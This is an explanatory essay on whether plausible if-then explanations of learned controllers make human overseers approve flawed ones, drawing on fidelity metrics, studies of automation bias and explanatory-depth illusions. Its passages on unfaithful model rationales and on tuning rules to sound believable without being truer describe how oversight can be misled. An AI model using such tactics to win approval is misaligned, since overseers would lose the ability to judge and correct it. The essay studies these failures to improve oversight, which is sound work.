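# Do plausible rule-based explanations lead people to approve flawed controllers?

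## Controllers, their rules and the decision to approve them

A controller, also called a policy, is a program that chooses what a robot, vehicle or software agent does next. It takes in a description of the current situation, such as the positions of nearby objects and the machine's own speed, and returns an action, such as braking or turning left. Engineers write many controllers by hand, but a growing number come from machine learning, and a person cannot usefully read the thousands of numerical weights in a neural network. The overseer, who decides whether to approve a controller for use, often receives a short list of if-then rules instead, which the developer presents as a description of how the controller behaves. These rules may help the overseer catch a bad controller, or they may sound so sensible that the overseer approves one.

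Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) describes the standard set-up, in which an agent observes a state, picks an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which determines its actions, to maximize the total reward over time. In the simplest case, the finished policy is a function π that assigns one action a to every state s, written π(s) = a.

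*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated car at a road junction as its running example. The car can slow down, hold its speed or speed up, and its inputs are the positions, velocities and headings of up to fifteen vehicles. It loses 5 points for a collision, earns 1 for arriving and also earns a reward for keeping up a high speed. It learns when to brake from these rewards and the traffic it happens to meet in training, rather than from explicit instructions, so it may behave poorly in situations that were rare in training.

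Developers have practical reasons for translating a neural-network policy into rules. Ringer and Tokio (2026) write in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* that such policies are typically not an option where a setting demands verification and accountability. Before release, developers also need to confirm that an agent's decisions match human expectations and comply with the law, and explanations are one tool for doing so, according to Gyevnar and Towers (2025) in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. For high-risk AI systems in use, the EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output correctly and to decide not to use it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

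An invented example will make the distinctions easier to hold on to. A company wants to run a delivery robot in its warehouse, and the safety manager who must approve it receives three rules:

1. Slow down near obstacles.
2. Stop if a person is ahead (in the direction of travel).
3. Otherwise, drive to the goal.

### Where the rules come from

The robot might run on those three lines, or they might only imitate the policy it runs on. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a policy from the start in a form that is readable, or at least lends itself to reading, and 34 that fit a readable imitation to an opaque policy. The formats overlap. Some policies are logic formulas, in which an action follows if certain conditions hold. Others use fuzzy rules, where a condition such as "near" can hold to a degree. Decision trees are the most common format, used in 27 of the 88 works. Each branching point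 tests something about the state, and each end point gives an action.

When a controller runs on its rules, any fault in its decisions is visible in them. The overseer may still miss it, and is much more likely to when the controller is large. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always trace which tests in a deep tree led to an action, but people cannot do the computation themselves. Ringer and Tokio respond by pruning. They try a simplification, run the policy again, and keep the change only if a statistical test shows that performance has not dropped by more than a set margin.

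Alternatively, the robot runs on a neural network and the three lines are surrogate rules, fitted afterwards to imitate it. The usual method is to run the controller, record what it does in each state, and search for a compact set of rules that reproduces the record. Veronese and colleagues do this with a program that looks for the shortest set of logical rules consistent with the examples. The network still controls the robot, so the rules can be wrong about how it behaves, and a fault in the network may not appear in them at all.

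One well-known method falls between these cases. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, train a decision tree to imitate a neural network and then use the tree as the controller, because software can check a tree for safety far more easily than a network. In a toy version of the video game Pong, their check found a case in which the tree would lose. After lengthening the paddle slightly, they could prove that the controller never loses. Saulières lists the method under surrogates, which fairly describes how the tree was made. For an approval decision, though, the tree counts as the controller if it is the program that will run the machine.

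Plain-language reasons are the kind of explanation least closely tied to how the machine works. For *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) asked people to play the arcade game Frogger and explain each move aloud, then trained a neural network on the transcripts to produce similar sentences for a software agent's moves. One version of the network, given only the frog's surroundings, explained a move to the right by citing cars to the left and in front. Another, given the whole board, explained the same move as a way to be more centred and gain time to react. Both explanations sound like a person playing Frogger, as intended, but the paper states that such rationales do not necessarily reveal how the agent decides.

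Newer systems write out their reasoning before they act. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) tested how closely the reasoning and the action are linked. They used 200 driving samples to compare a driving model before and after reinforcement learning, and an annotator judged whether the written reasoning fitted the scene. The later version frequently predicted better paths even where its reasoning had stayed the same or got worse, so the link is weak at best. If the link were strong, they explain, a model that writes that it is changing lanes because of a fallen tree would stay in its lane once somebody edited the tree out of the picture.

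Training a language model to give better reasons does not show that those reasons are faithful either. In *Why2Speak* (2026), training raised the agreement between a model's stated reasons and the expected ones from 0.378 to as much as 0.474. *Why2Speak* warns against reading this as evidence that the reasons had become more faithful, because giving the expected reasons is a different skill from reporting what caused the decision.

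### Fidelity

The usual score for surrogate rules is fidelity, the share of situations in which they give the same output as the controller. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) already defined it as accuracy in imitating a black box. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, use the formula

F = (1/|S|) · Σ 1[π_rules(s) = π_controller(s)],

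where the sum runs over all sampled states s in the set S, and the bracket counts 1 if the two actions agree and 0 if they do not. *ReShap* (2026) still reports fidelity as agreement of this kind.

The warehouse robot's controller could have a fault that makes it ignore people when the robot reverses. If reversing makes up 2% of the logged situations and the three rules match the controller everywhere else, their fidelity is at least 98%, even though they omit the fault. The true figure would probably be higher, since the rules and the controller disagree only when someone is standing behind the robot. If that happens in one of every twenty reversing situations, they disagree in one logged situation in a thousand, and fidelity is 99.9%. A careful safety manager who compared fifty randomly chosen logged situations with the rules would have about a 95% chance of finding no mismatch.

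The trouble is that fidelity gives every situation the same weight. Bastani and colleagues prove how badly this can go. They construct a task with two imitations of a good policy. One departs from the original at only a vanishing share of the steps and forfeits the entire reward; the other departs from it at a large share of the steps and loses almost nothing. What decides the outcome is whether the imitation is right in the critical states, where a single wrong action ruins everything that follows. Qian and Zhao saw something similar in Atari games. A surrogate for a Ms. Pac-Man policy matched it in 82.9% of states and played badly, while a surrogate for a Road Runner policy matched in only 54.7% and played better than the original. (So low fidelity is no proof of a bad controller, either.)

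A rule can also match a controller's actions without explaining why it takes them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of software that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. A model that uses only age and criminal history could have a surrogate that uses race, because race correlates with both in the data. The surrogate would match most of the model's predictions but misdescribe how the model makes them. In the warehouse, the network might respond to high-visibility vests rather than to people. If everyone in the logs wears a vest, the rule "stop if a person is ahead" has perfect fidelity on those logs, but it wrongly predicts that the network will stop for a visitor without one.

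### Plausibility

Plausibility is how sensible an explanation seems to its reader, whether or not it is true of the controller. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They note that an explanation can have either property without the other, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it. According to *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022), plausibility also depends on the user's knowledge and biases, so the same three rules might reassure a safety manager and worry a robotics engineer who wonders about reversing.

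The rules that Veronese and colleagues extracted from warehouse agents show that readers cannot judge how accurate rules are by how sensible they seem. Under one rule, an agent that carries nothing moves forward if a shelf due for delivery is at most one cell to the north. This makes sense, and the paper calls the rules "human-readable and, apparently, meaningful". Yet their activation rate, which measures how often the rules yield the action that the agent took, peaked at almost 30%. (This measure is close to fidelity but not identical, since a set of rules can yield several actions at once, or none.) The rate was generally lower in warehouses larger than the one in which the agents had trained.

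Faithful explanations can also be implausible. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) cites a system for explaining text classifiers whose explanations had good fidelity but made no sense to human readers.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. That seems right for an overseer who has only the text, but too strong for one who can also run the controller, since a single test with a dummy behind a reversing robot would expose the false rule. Plausible rules do harm mainly if the overseer believes they make such a test unnecessary.

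### Two ways to be wrong

An overseer who must say yes or no to a controller can make two errors, and each has its own cost.

| | The controller is sound | The controller is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer approves** | Correct approval | Wrongful approval |
| **Overseer rejects** | Wrongful rejection | Correct rejection |

An overseer who wrongly approves a controller can give the warehouse a robot that runs over people when it reverses. One who wrongly rejects a controller keeps a good robot out, and the warehouse may use an older, more dangerous machine instead. An overseer can avoid the first error by rejecting every controller, or the second by approving every controller, so neither error rate is very informative without the other.

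Rules may push people towards wrongful approval through two psychological biases. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own checking. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) credits the idea to Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 1999. The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that one understands how something works better than one does.

One way rules could lead people to approve flawed controllers is by raising approval of all controllers. Suppose that overseers approve 60% of sound controllers and 40% of flawed ones without rules, but 75% and 55% with them. The rules have then made overseers more lenient. In a study that used only sound controllers, this would look like a success.

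Rules would help people tell sound controllers from flawed ones if approval moved instead to 75% for sound controllers and 25% for flawed ones. Statisticians call this effect sensitivity and distinguish it from response bias, a general shift towards approving or rejecting. Sensitivity can improve only if the rules differ visibly between good and bad controllers. The warehouse robot's three rules would be the same for a robot that stops for people in both directions, so an overseer who reads only the rules cannot tell which robot to approve, however carefully he or she reads. A fourth rule, "when reversing, do not stop for people", would show the difference.

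To test whether plausibility matters apart from truth, an experimenter has to vary how sensible the rules sound while keeping their accuracy fixed, and the reverse. Jacovi and Goldberg show why by imagining a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer, but users would make better decisions with them because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct answers. Rules for controllers could work in the same way if good controllers tended to yield tidier rules. An overseer who trusted tidy rules would then do well on average, but would still approve a robot that reverses into people if its rules were tidy.

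## Psychology experiments on why explanations persuade

Tidy rules could win an overseer's approval in three ways. They may give the overseer a sense of understanding the robot, look like a justification whatever they contain, or replace checks that the overseer would otherwise have made. Psychologists have tested each of these effects, mostly with zips, photocopiers and flight simulators rather than controllers. Each effect would produce wrongful approvals under different conditions, so a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

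### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to think they understand how a zip works until they have to explain it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure Rozenblit and Keil used to demonstrate this in 2002. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they had to explain the items. They also overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

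Rozenblit and Keil checked whether participants were only bluffing at first because they did not expect a test. An explicit warning of the test made the drop in their self-rated understanding smaller, but it was still significant, according to a passage quoted in Skeptophilia's blog post *The illusion of understanding* (2015).

Explanations may persuade partly because people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that the question "How does this work?" can refer to either. Rules for a controller can cause the same confusion. A safety manager who has read a warehouse robot's rule "stop if a person is ahead" knows what the robot is supposed to do, and may mistake that for knowing how it recognises a person.

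Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, adapted the procedure to explanations of software. Their participants played private lenders on an invented website, where a machine-learning model predicted the risk that each borrower would default. A spreadsheet listed 16 loan requests at a time and coloured the cells red or blue, depending on whether that detail raised or lowered the predicted risk. Forty people took part with a moderator present on a video call, and 107 took part online on their own. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points, with these averages:

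| Time of the rating | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing out how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight questions about what it would predict | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their own test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

After seeing their results, 63% of the moderated participants and 72% of the online ones lowered the rating they had given after exploring the explanations. Their early confidence was largely unfounded, as the online group answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

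It is less clear that the explanations caused the illusion. Online participants rated their understanding at 4.33 after seeing only predictions. A rating of 4 meant they thought they understood the relative importance of the details the model used, which they had not yet been shown. Seeing the coloured cells raised the rating by only 0.42 points. Every participant also saw the explanations before the test, so we can't tell how far the ratings would have fallen without them. The colours explained individual predictions, whereas a list of rules covers every situation and might give people a stronger sense of understanding the whole controller.

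If this illusion leads to wrongful approvals, giving overseers rules should make them both more confident that they understand a controller and more likely to approve it, whether it is flawed or sound. Overseers who then discover how badly they predict a controller's behavior should approve fewer controllers. If the discovery lowered their ratings of their own understanding but didn't change their approvals, that would count against the idea.

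Asking people to explain or predict a model's behaviour has had mixed results as a remedy. In the loan experiment, writing out how the model works lowered ratings significantly when a moderator was present, but not online, where people spent less time on it (6.7 minutes on average, against 10.9). Answering the prediction questions did not lower ratings in either group, but showing people how their answers compared with the model's lowered them in both. For the warehouse robot, that would mean asking the safety manager what the robot will do when someone stands behind it as it reverses, and then running the test. Writing down a prediction might not be enough to make the manager doubt it.

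The effect of explaining also depends on what people are asked to explain. Kling's *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth* quotes the abstract of a study by Fernbach and colleagues on public policies. Asking people to explain in detail how a policy works reduced their illusion of understanding and made their views more moderate, but asking them to list their reasons for preferring it did neither. A box marked "reasons for approval" on an approval form would therefore probably do little to reduce approvers' illusion of understanding.

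Even a real loss of confidence might not help overseers pick out the bad controllers. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers and colleagues (2023) found that explaining one thing also makes people less confident that they understand unrelated things. That looks more like general humility than the discovery of a particular gap. Humbler overseers might reject more controllers, good and bad alike, which would shift their response bias without improving their sensitivity.

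*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they put too much faith in the source's authority. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that scientific explanations are always incomplete and recommends treating them as provisional claims that should be tested and might be refuted. These are arguments rather than experiments, but Heck's advice fits the loan study, where people lost confidence once they saw their predictions fail.

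### Reasons that carry no information

"Because I have to make copies" is a poor reason for pushing in at a photocopier. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested whether it works anyway. An experimenter approached 120 people at a university copier in New York, just before they put their money in, and asked to go first with either 5 or 20 pages. Some people heard the bare request, some heard the empty reason, and others heard a real one, "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more. These shares of people agreed:

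| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small favour** | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| **Large favour** | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script in which they agree to a request if it comes with any reason, and that they attend to what the reason says only when agreeing takes some effort. Popular accounts tend to omit that the empty reason made no difference when the favour was large.

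The effect for small favours is also shaky. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, estimates the gap between giving no reason and giving an empty one at 33 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves such an estimate, is 14 points, so the result barely meets the usual standard for ruling out chance. The evidence that empty reasons work better for small favours than for large ones is weaker still, with a difference of 33 points and a standard error of 19.

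Folkes ran four follow-up studies for *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), three of them at copying machines. In one of the copier studies, people agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick, so they were evidently listening. The other two, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the 1978 results, but Folkes did not repeat the original conditions exactly. Langer and colleagues replied that people are mindful only some of the time. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether people are mindful when they decide to approve a controller.

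Another of the 1978 experiments is closer to an approval decision, because it involved paperwork. Langer and colleagues posted a pointless questionnaire to 40 doctors and 40 people from the telephone directory. Some covering letters had a form that the experimenters thought usual, either a signed request or an unsigned demand. The others were unsigned requests or signed demands. Among the doctors, 55% returned the questionnaire with a usual letter and 32% with an unusual one. The people from the directory showed no such preference (20% with a usual letter and 37% with an unusual one). Langer and colleagues suggest that the doctors had more practice with letters of this sort. If so, overseers who sign off controllers every week could be the most easily satisfied by a document that looks right, although groups of about 20 are weak evidence for that.

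Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty explanations in software. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imagined mother who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten saw fuller ones that also gave the system's certainty. Two people in the group without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw the empty explanations and all ten who saw the fuller ones. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did.

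The change in behaviour makes this result more interesting than a questionnaire alone, but the supposedly empty explanations had some content. One was that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have responded to the promise of the best result rather than to the form of the sentence. With ten people per group, a gap of four against none would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

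Other experiments suggest that people do attend to an explanation's content. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, had participants use an image classifier. When its explanations made little sense to humans, participants underestimated its accuracy, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to tell winning Eurovision songs from losing ones with help from an AI. People given plausible but unfaithful explanations were less likely to follow the AI than people given no explanation. However, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

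A direct test for controllers would use an empty rule, such as "the robot takes the action that its policy selects". If the form of a reason is enough to persuade, overseers who read this rule should approve more flawed controllers than overseers who read nothing, and about as many as those who read sensible rules. If the empty rule made no difference, rules would have to persuade through their content. Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with empty ones for this reason. On present evidence, it seems more likely that rules persuade through their content. The copier experiment is still some reason to worry, because signing an approval takes very little effort, far less than testing a robot, even when the consequences are serious.

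### Automation bias

An overseer can also approve a bad controller without finding its rules especially convincing, because the rules seem to make further checking unnecessary. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues), a study of pilots who flew aircraft with electronic displays, divides automation bias into two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system gave no warning of it. In a commission error, a person follows the system when it is wrong.

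Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The computer was highly reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, and the half who had the computer's help had far lower response rates than those who had only their instruments.

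*Automation* compares performance on the same events with and without such an aid. Participants with the aid did modestly better on events where it made no error, but worse on events where it failed. The paper attributes their omission errors to the presence of the aid rather than to a general tendency towards complacency.

Rules could have the same double effect on approvals. If the developer's list includes the reversing fault, the safety manager will spot it faster than by watching the robot. If the list leaves it out, the manager may never think of testing the robot in reverse. If automation bias is at work, overseers with rules would check less, and would miss more of the faults that the rules omit, than overseers who had the same robot and logs but no rules. They might also accept a false rule even when a log contradicts it. Automation bias would seem less likely if overseers with rules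 ran as many tests as the others and caught the omitted faults just as often.

This pattern also separates automation bias from the illusion of explanatory depth, because an overseer can skip a test without feeling that they understand the robot well. Asking such a person to explain how the robot works might not help, but requiring a test in reverse would. The flight experiments are an imperfect guide to how strong the effect would be. Someone monitoring a simulated flight must watch for events and respond as they occur, while a safety manager can take a week over one decision. However, cockpit instruments show the true state of the aircraft, and a manager has to arrange a test to get equivalent information.

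*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies in which students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also classified each slide. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids. Explaining why the aid might err raised both trust in the aid and reliance on it.

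The explanation did not make the aid better at finding soldiers. Relying on an aid more would improve decisions if the aid is good and worsen them if it is bad. Suppose the safety manager sees the warehouse robot brake late, and the developer explains that its sensor was dusty. This explanation may prevent a wrongful rejection if it is true, but it may lead to a wrongful approval if the real cause is a fault in the robot's policy. Dzindolet's result suggests that such explanations would raise approval in both cases. Evidence against this would be that overseers became more lenient only when the explanation was true, for instance because they cleaned the sensor and tried again.

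### What makes a rule believable

Unlike the experiments described so far, *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) used if-then rules, though they concerned mushrooms, films, traffic deaths and the quality of life in cities rather than controllers. The researchers used software to generate 158 pairs of rules, each with a shorter and a longer rule of roughly equal statistical quality, and asked people online which was more plausible. Across five experiments, they collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people. They chose topics in which a layperson could understand a rule but could not reliably judge whether it was true. An overseer who has rules but cannot run the controller is in a similar position.

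Researchers in machine learning usually assume that people prefer short rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues measured people's preferences between shorter and longer rules in four subjects. In one pair, the short rule called a mushroom edible if it smells of anise, and the long one called it edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. They measured preferences with Kendall's τ, a correlation that is positive if people favour longer rules and zero if length makes no difference. People favoured the longer rules for mushrooms (τ = 0.37) and cities (τ = 0.20), and showed no clear preference for traffic and films, where τ was close to zero.

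People may prefer longer rules partly because they misread the word "and". If somebody invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, the guests need not be both, but in a rule every condition must hold at once. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with extra screening questions about the meaning of "and". The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (τ = −0.03) but fell only to τ = 0.28 for mushrooms. The extra questions also raised the share of people who failed the entry quiz from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so the remaining participants may have differed in more than their understanding of "and".

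Reading "and" as "or" in a controller's rules could be dangerous. A manager who thinks "stop if a person is ahead and the robot is moving fast" covers either case will expect the robot to stop far more often than it does. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, cite experiments in which about a quarter of participants misread "and" this way. They suggest wording such as "and also", or a decision tree, which shows visually that all the conditions must hold.

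People also give more weight to how often a rule is right than to how many cases it is based on. Fürnkranz and colleagues showed one group both figures for pairs of rules about films. In one pair, the first rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%) and the second for 29 of 55 (53%). People tended to prefer the rule with the higher percentage (τ = 0.24), but the number of cases had no detectable influence (τ = −0.08). A developer could therefore mislead people, even unintentionally, by reporting that a robot stopped for people in 100% of 12 trials. Kliegr and colleagues recommend showing raw counts rather than percentages alone. That may help, but participants in the film experiment saw the raw counts too and still gave them little weight.

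A single highly relevant condition can make a whole rule believable. Other participants rated how relevant each condition was, and the plausibility of a rule about cities rose with the relevance of its most relevant condition (τ = 0.31). For mushrooms, plausibility rose with the relevance of the most relevant attribute (τ = 0.27) but fell slightly with the average relevance of the attributes (τ = −0.11). A robot's rule that mentions people may therefore sound safe regardless of its other conditions.

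Kliegr and colleagues review twenty cognitive biases that could affect how people read rules. One is the tendency to average probabilities instead of multiplying them. If a rule has three independent conditions, each with a probability of 0.8, all three hold only 51% of the time, but a reader who averages them will estimate 80%. Another is the tendency to find a statement more believable after hearing it repeatedly, whether or not it is true. Software that extracts rules often produces many that overlap, so an overseer could read six slightly different versions of the claim that the robot stops for people. Kliegr and colleagues draw these findings from general psychology and call for experiments on rules themselves.

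People who want to check a hypothesis tend to examine cases that they expect to confirm it. Psychologists call this the positive test strategy, and it is perhaps the habit most relevant to approval decisions. In a classic task, participants see the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and try to discover the rule behind them by proposing other sequences. The rule is that the numbers rise, but many people fail to find it, presumably because they test only sequences that fit their first guess. A safety manager who reads "stop if a person is ahead" may likewise test the robot by standing in front of it, and be reassured. Plausible rules could therefore cause a wrongful approval even when the overseer tests the robot. Kliegr and colleagues mention an experiment in which instructions to consider evidence on both sides cut the incidence of a related bias from 50% to 27.5%.

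In the rule experiments, plausibility could change while accuracy stayed about the same. This does not show that approval changes with plausibility, because participants chose between two rules of similar quality and had no flawed controller to approve. Someone judging a single rule may behave differently, for instance by tending to call it "valid" regardless of its content, an affirmation bias that has been observed with robot rules.

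In earlier work that Fürnkranz and colleagues describe, people trusted rules more when their conditions were related in meaning. They could accept that a European capital of culture with many book publishers has a high quality of life, but found the rule less plausible if the second condition was the number of airlines founded there. Researchers modified a rule-learning program to favour related conditions, without a significant loss of accuracy. A developer could use the same method to make rules more believable without making them truer. An experimenter could use it to give overseers two descriptions of the same flawed controller that differ only in plausibility. If overseers approved the controller equally often with either description, people's preferences between rules would have little effect on what they approve.

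## Experiments on taking a system's advice one decision at a time

Most experiments on explained advice follow the same pattern. Participants see a case, such as a patient's details or a photograph of a bird, together with a computer system's recommendation. Some also see an explanation before they decide. The experimenters know the right answers and make some of the recommendations wrong on purpose. They compare participants who saw explanations with those who didn't, to learn whether explanations change how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice, which is called overreliance. In a common variant, participants commit to an answer before they see the advice, so experimenters can tell a person who followed bad advice from one who would have made the same mistake alone.

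For the warehouse robot, the safety manager would see one situation at a time, along with the action the robot proposes and the rule behind it. The manager would accept or veto each action and would never have to judge the robot as a whole.

### Rules that explain a single recommendation

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating XAI*, compared if-then rules with examples and with no explanation. Healthy Dutch volunteers imagined that they had type 1 diabetes, and a fictional system advised them to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. Each situation listed three factors, such as hours of sleep, planned exercise and the temperature. The rules gave the condition that led to the advice and the condition that would have led to the alternative. For example, the system might advise a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and a normal dose if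 it were above 30. The examples described a similar past situation in which the same advice had proved correct, and a different one in which the alternative had proved correct.

The first of two experiments tested understanding, with 45 people in three equal groups. After 18 practice situations, they saw 30 new ones, predicted the system's advice and picked the factor that decided it. People who had seen rules picked the right factor significantly more often than the others, although people without explanations picked it nearly 70% of the time (guessing would give 33%). Rules did not significantly improve the predictions. They made people feel they understood the system better, but this feeling did not detectably correlate with how well people predicted its advice (r = −0.007).

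The second experiment, with 45 other people, tested how they used the advice. The system was wrong in 6 of the 18 practice situations, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been right. They then made 30 more decisions. People followed the advice more often when it came with examples (p < 0.001) or rules (p = 0.049) than when it came with no explanation. The result for rules is fragile because it barely passes the usual significance threshold and comes from an analysis that leaves out one participant, who saw rules and followed the advice only a third of the time. Van der Waa and colleagues note that this exclusion affected the outcome. The groups did not differ significantly in how many decisions they got right (p = 0.192).

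Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that both kinds of explanation seem to persuade people to follow advice even when it is incorrect. Their measure combines right and wrong advice, so it cannot show whether explanations affected the two differently. But the system was right two-thirds of the time, so anyone who followed it more often than that must have followed some wrong advice. The accuracy result also fits a change in response bias with no improvement in sensitivity, where explanations make people more likely to follow any advice, right or wrong. If they raised that likelihood by 12 percentage points, people would gain 8 points of accuracy from the right advice and lose 4 from the wrong, and an experiment with 15 people per group could easily miss a net gain of 4 points.

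The rules accurately described the system, which makes the result more worrying. The system's mistakes came from wrong thresholds. For example, it treated heat as a reason for a higher dose only above 31 degrees, when the correct threshold was 26. The rules stated these wrong thresholds, but people could recognise the fault only if they had worked out the correct threshold from the practice situations. A safety manager could likewise spot an obviously bad rule, such as "When reversing, do not stop for people", but miss the fault in "Slow down within half a metre of an obstacle" if they did not know that the robot needs two metres to stop.

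Rules had no such effect in a larger experiment. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues had 300 people make 50 decisions each. Half judged whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years, and half judged whether a person had a high or low income. Within each half, 50 people decided alone, 50 saw a computer's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an if-then rule called an anchor. An anchor lists conditions that are enough to fix the prediction, whatever the person's other details are.

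The income predictions were right 84% of the time on average. People did better with these predictions than alone, but adding the rules did not significantly improve their performance further (p = 0.28). The predictions about reoffending were right 69% of the time, and neither they nor the rules significantly changed how well people did. People followed right advice more often than wrong advice, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. The rules did not detectably improve this ability or make people follow the advice more often overall.

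The groups in Alufaisan's experiment were more than three times as large as van der Waa's, so its finding that rules did not increase compliance deserves more weight than van der Waa's result, which had a p-value of 0.049. Unlike van der Waa's participants, Alufaisan's learned after every decision whether they had been right, which may have kept them from relying on the rules. An overseer rarely gets such feedback before approving a controller.

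### Persuasion that looks like help

If a system is right more often than the people it advises, anything that makes them follow it more will improve their decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, note that earlier studies found gains from explanations only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the best team of person and AI. In such a study, an explanation could improve decisions by leading people to follow the AI without thinking for themselves.

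Bansal and colleagues therefore used three tasks in which the AI was about as accurate as people. In such tasks, following the AI more often improves accuracy on average only if people choose the right moments to follow it. People who received the AI's advice made better decisions than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not improve decisions further, but it made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

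This is the strongest evidence here that explanations can shift response bias without improving sensitivity. It also suggests that if a developer reports that operators made better decisions once they could see a robot's rules, the first thing to ask is how good the robot was compared with the operators.

Showing people more of a model can make its mistakes harder to catch. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had people predict apartment prices with help from a model that used either two features or eight. For one apartment priced at 649,000, the two-feature model predicted 1.19 million and the eight-feature model predicted 1.1 million. According to Alufaisan and colleagues, the experiment showed that explanation overloaded people with information and made them less able to detect the model's mistakes. Someone busy working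 out how a model weighs each feature may not notice that its prediction is far too high.

Professional training does not reliably protect people either. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. It also cites a test of a tool for choosing psychiatric medication, in which explanations did not protect clinicians from recommendations the researchers had deliberately made poor.

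### Cheaper checking and forced thinking

Explanations do help in some experiments, such as one where people judged the fat content of food from photographs and one where they tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Alufaisan and colleagues, who mention both, suggest that explanations may help only when the material is highly intuitive. People can then compare the stated reason with what they see.

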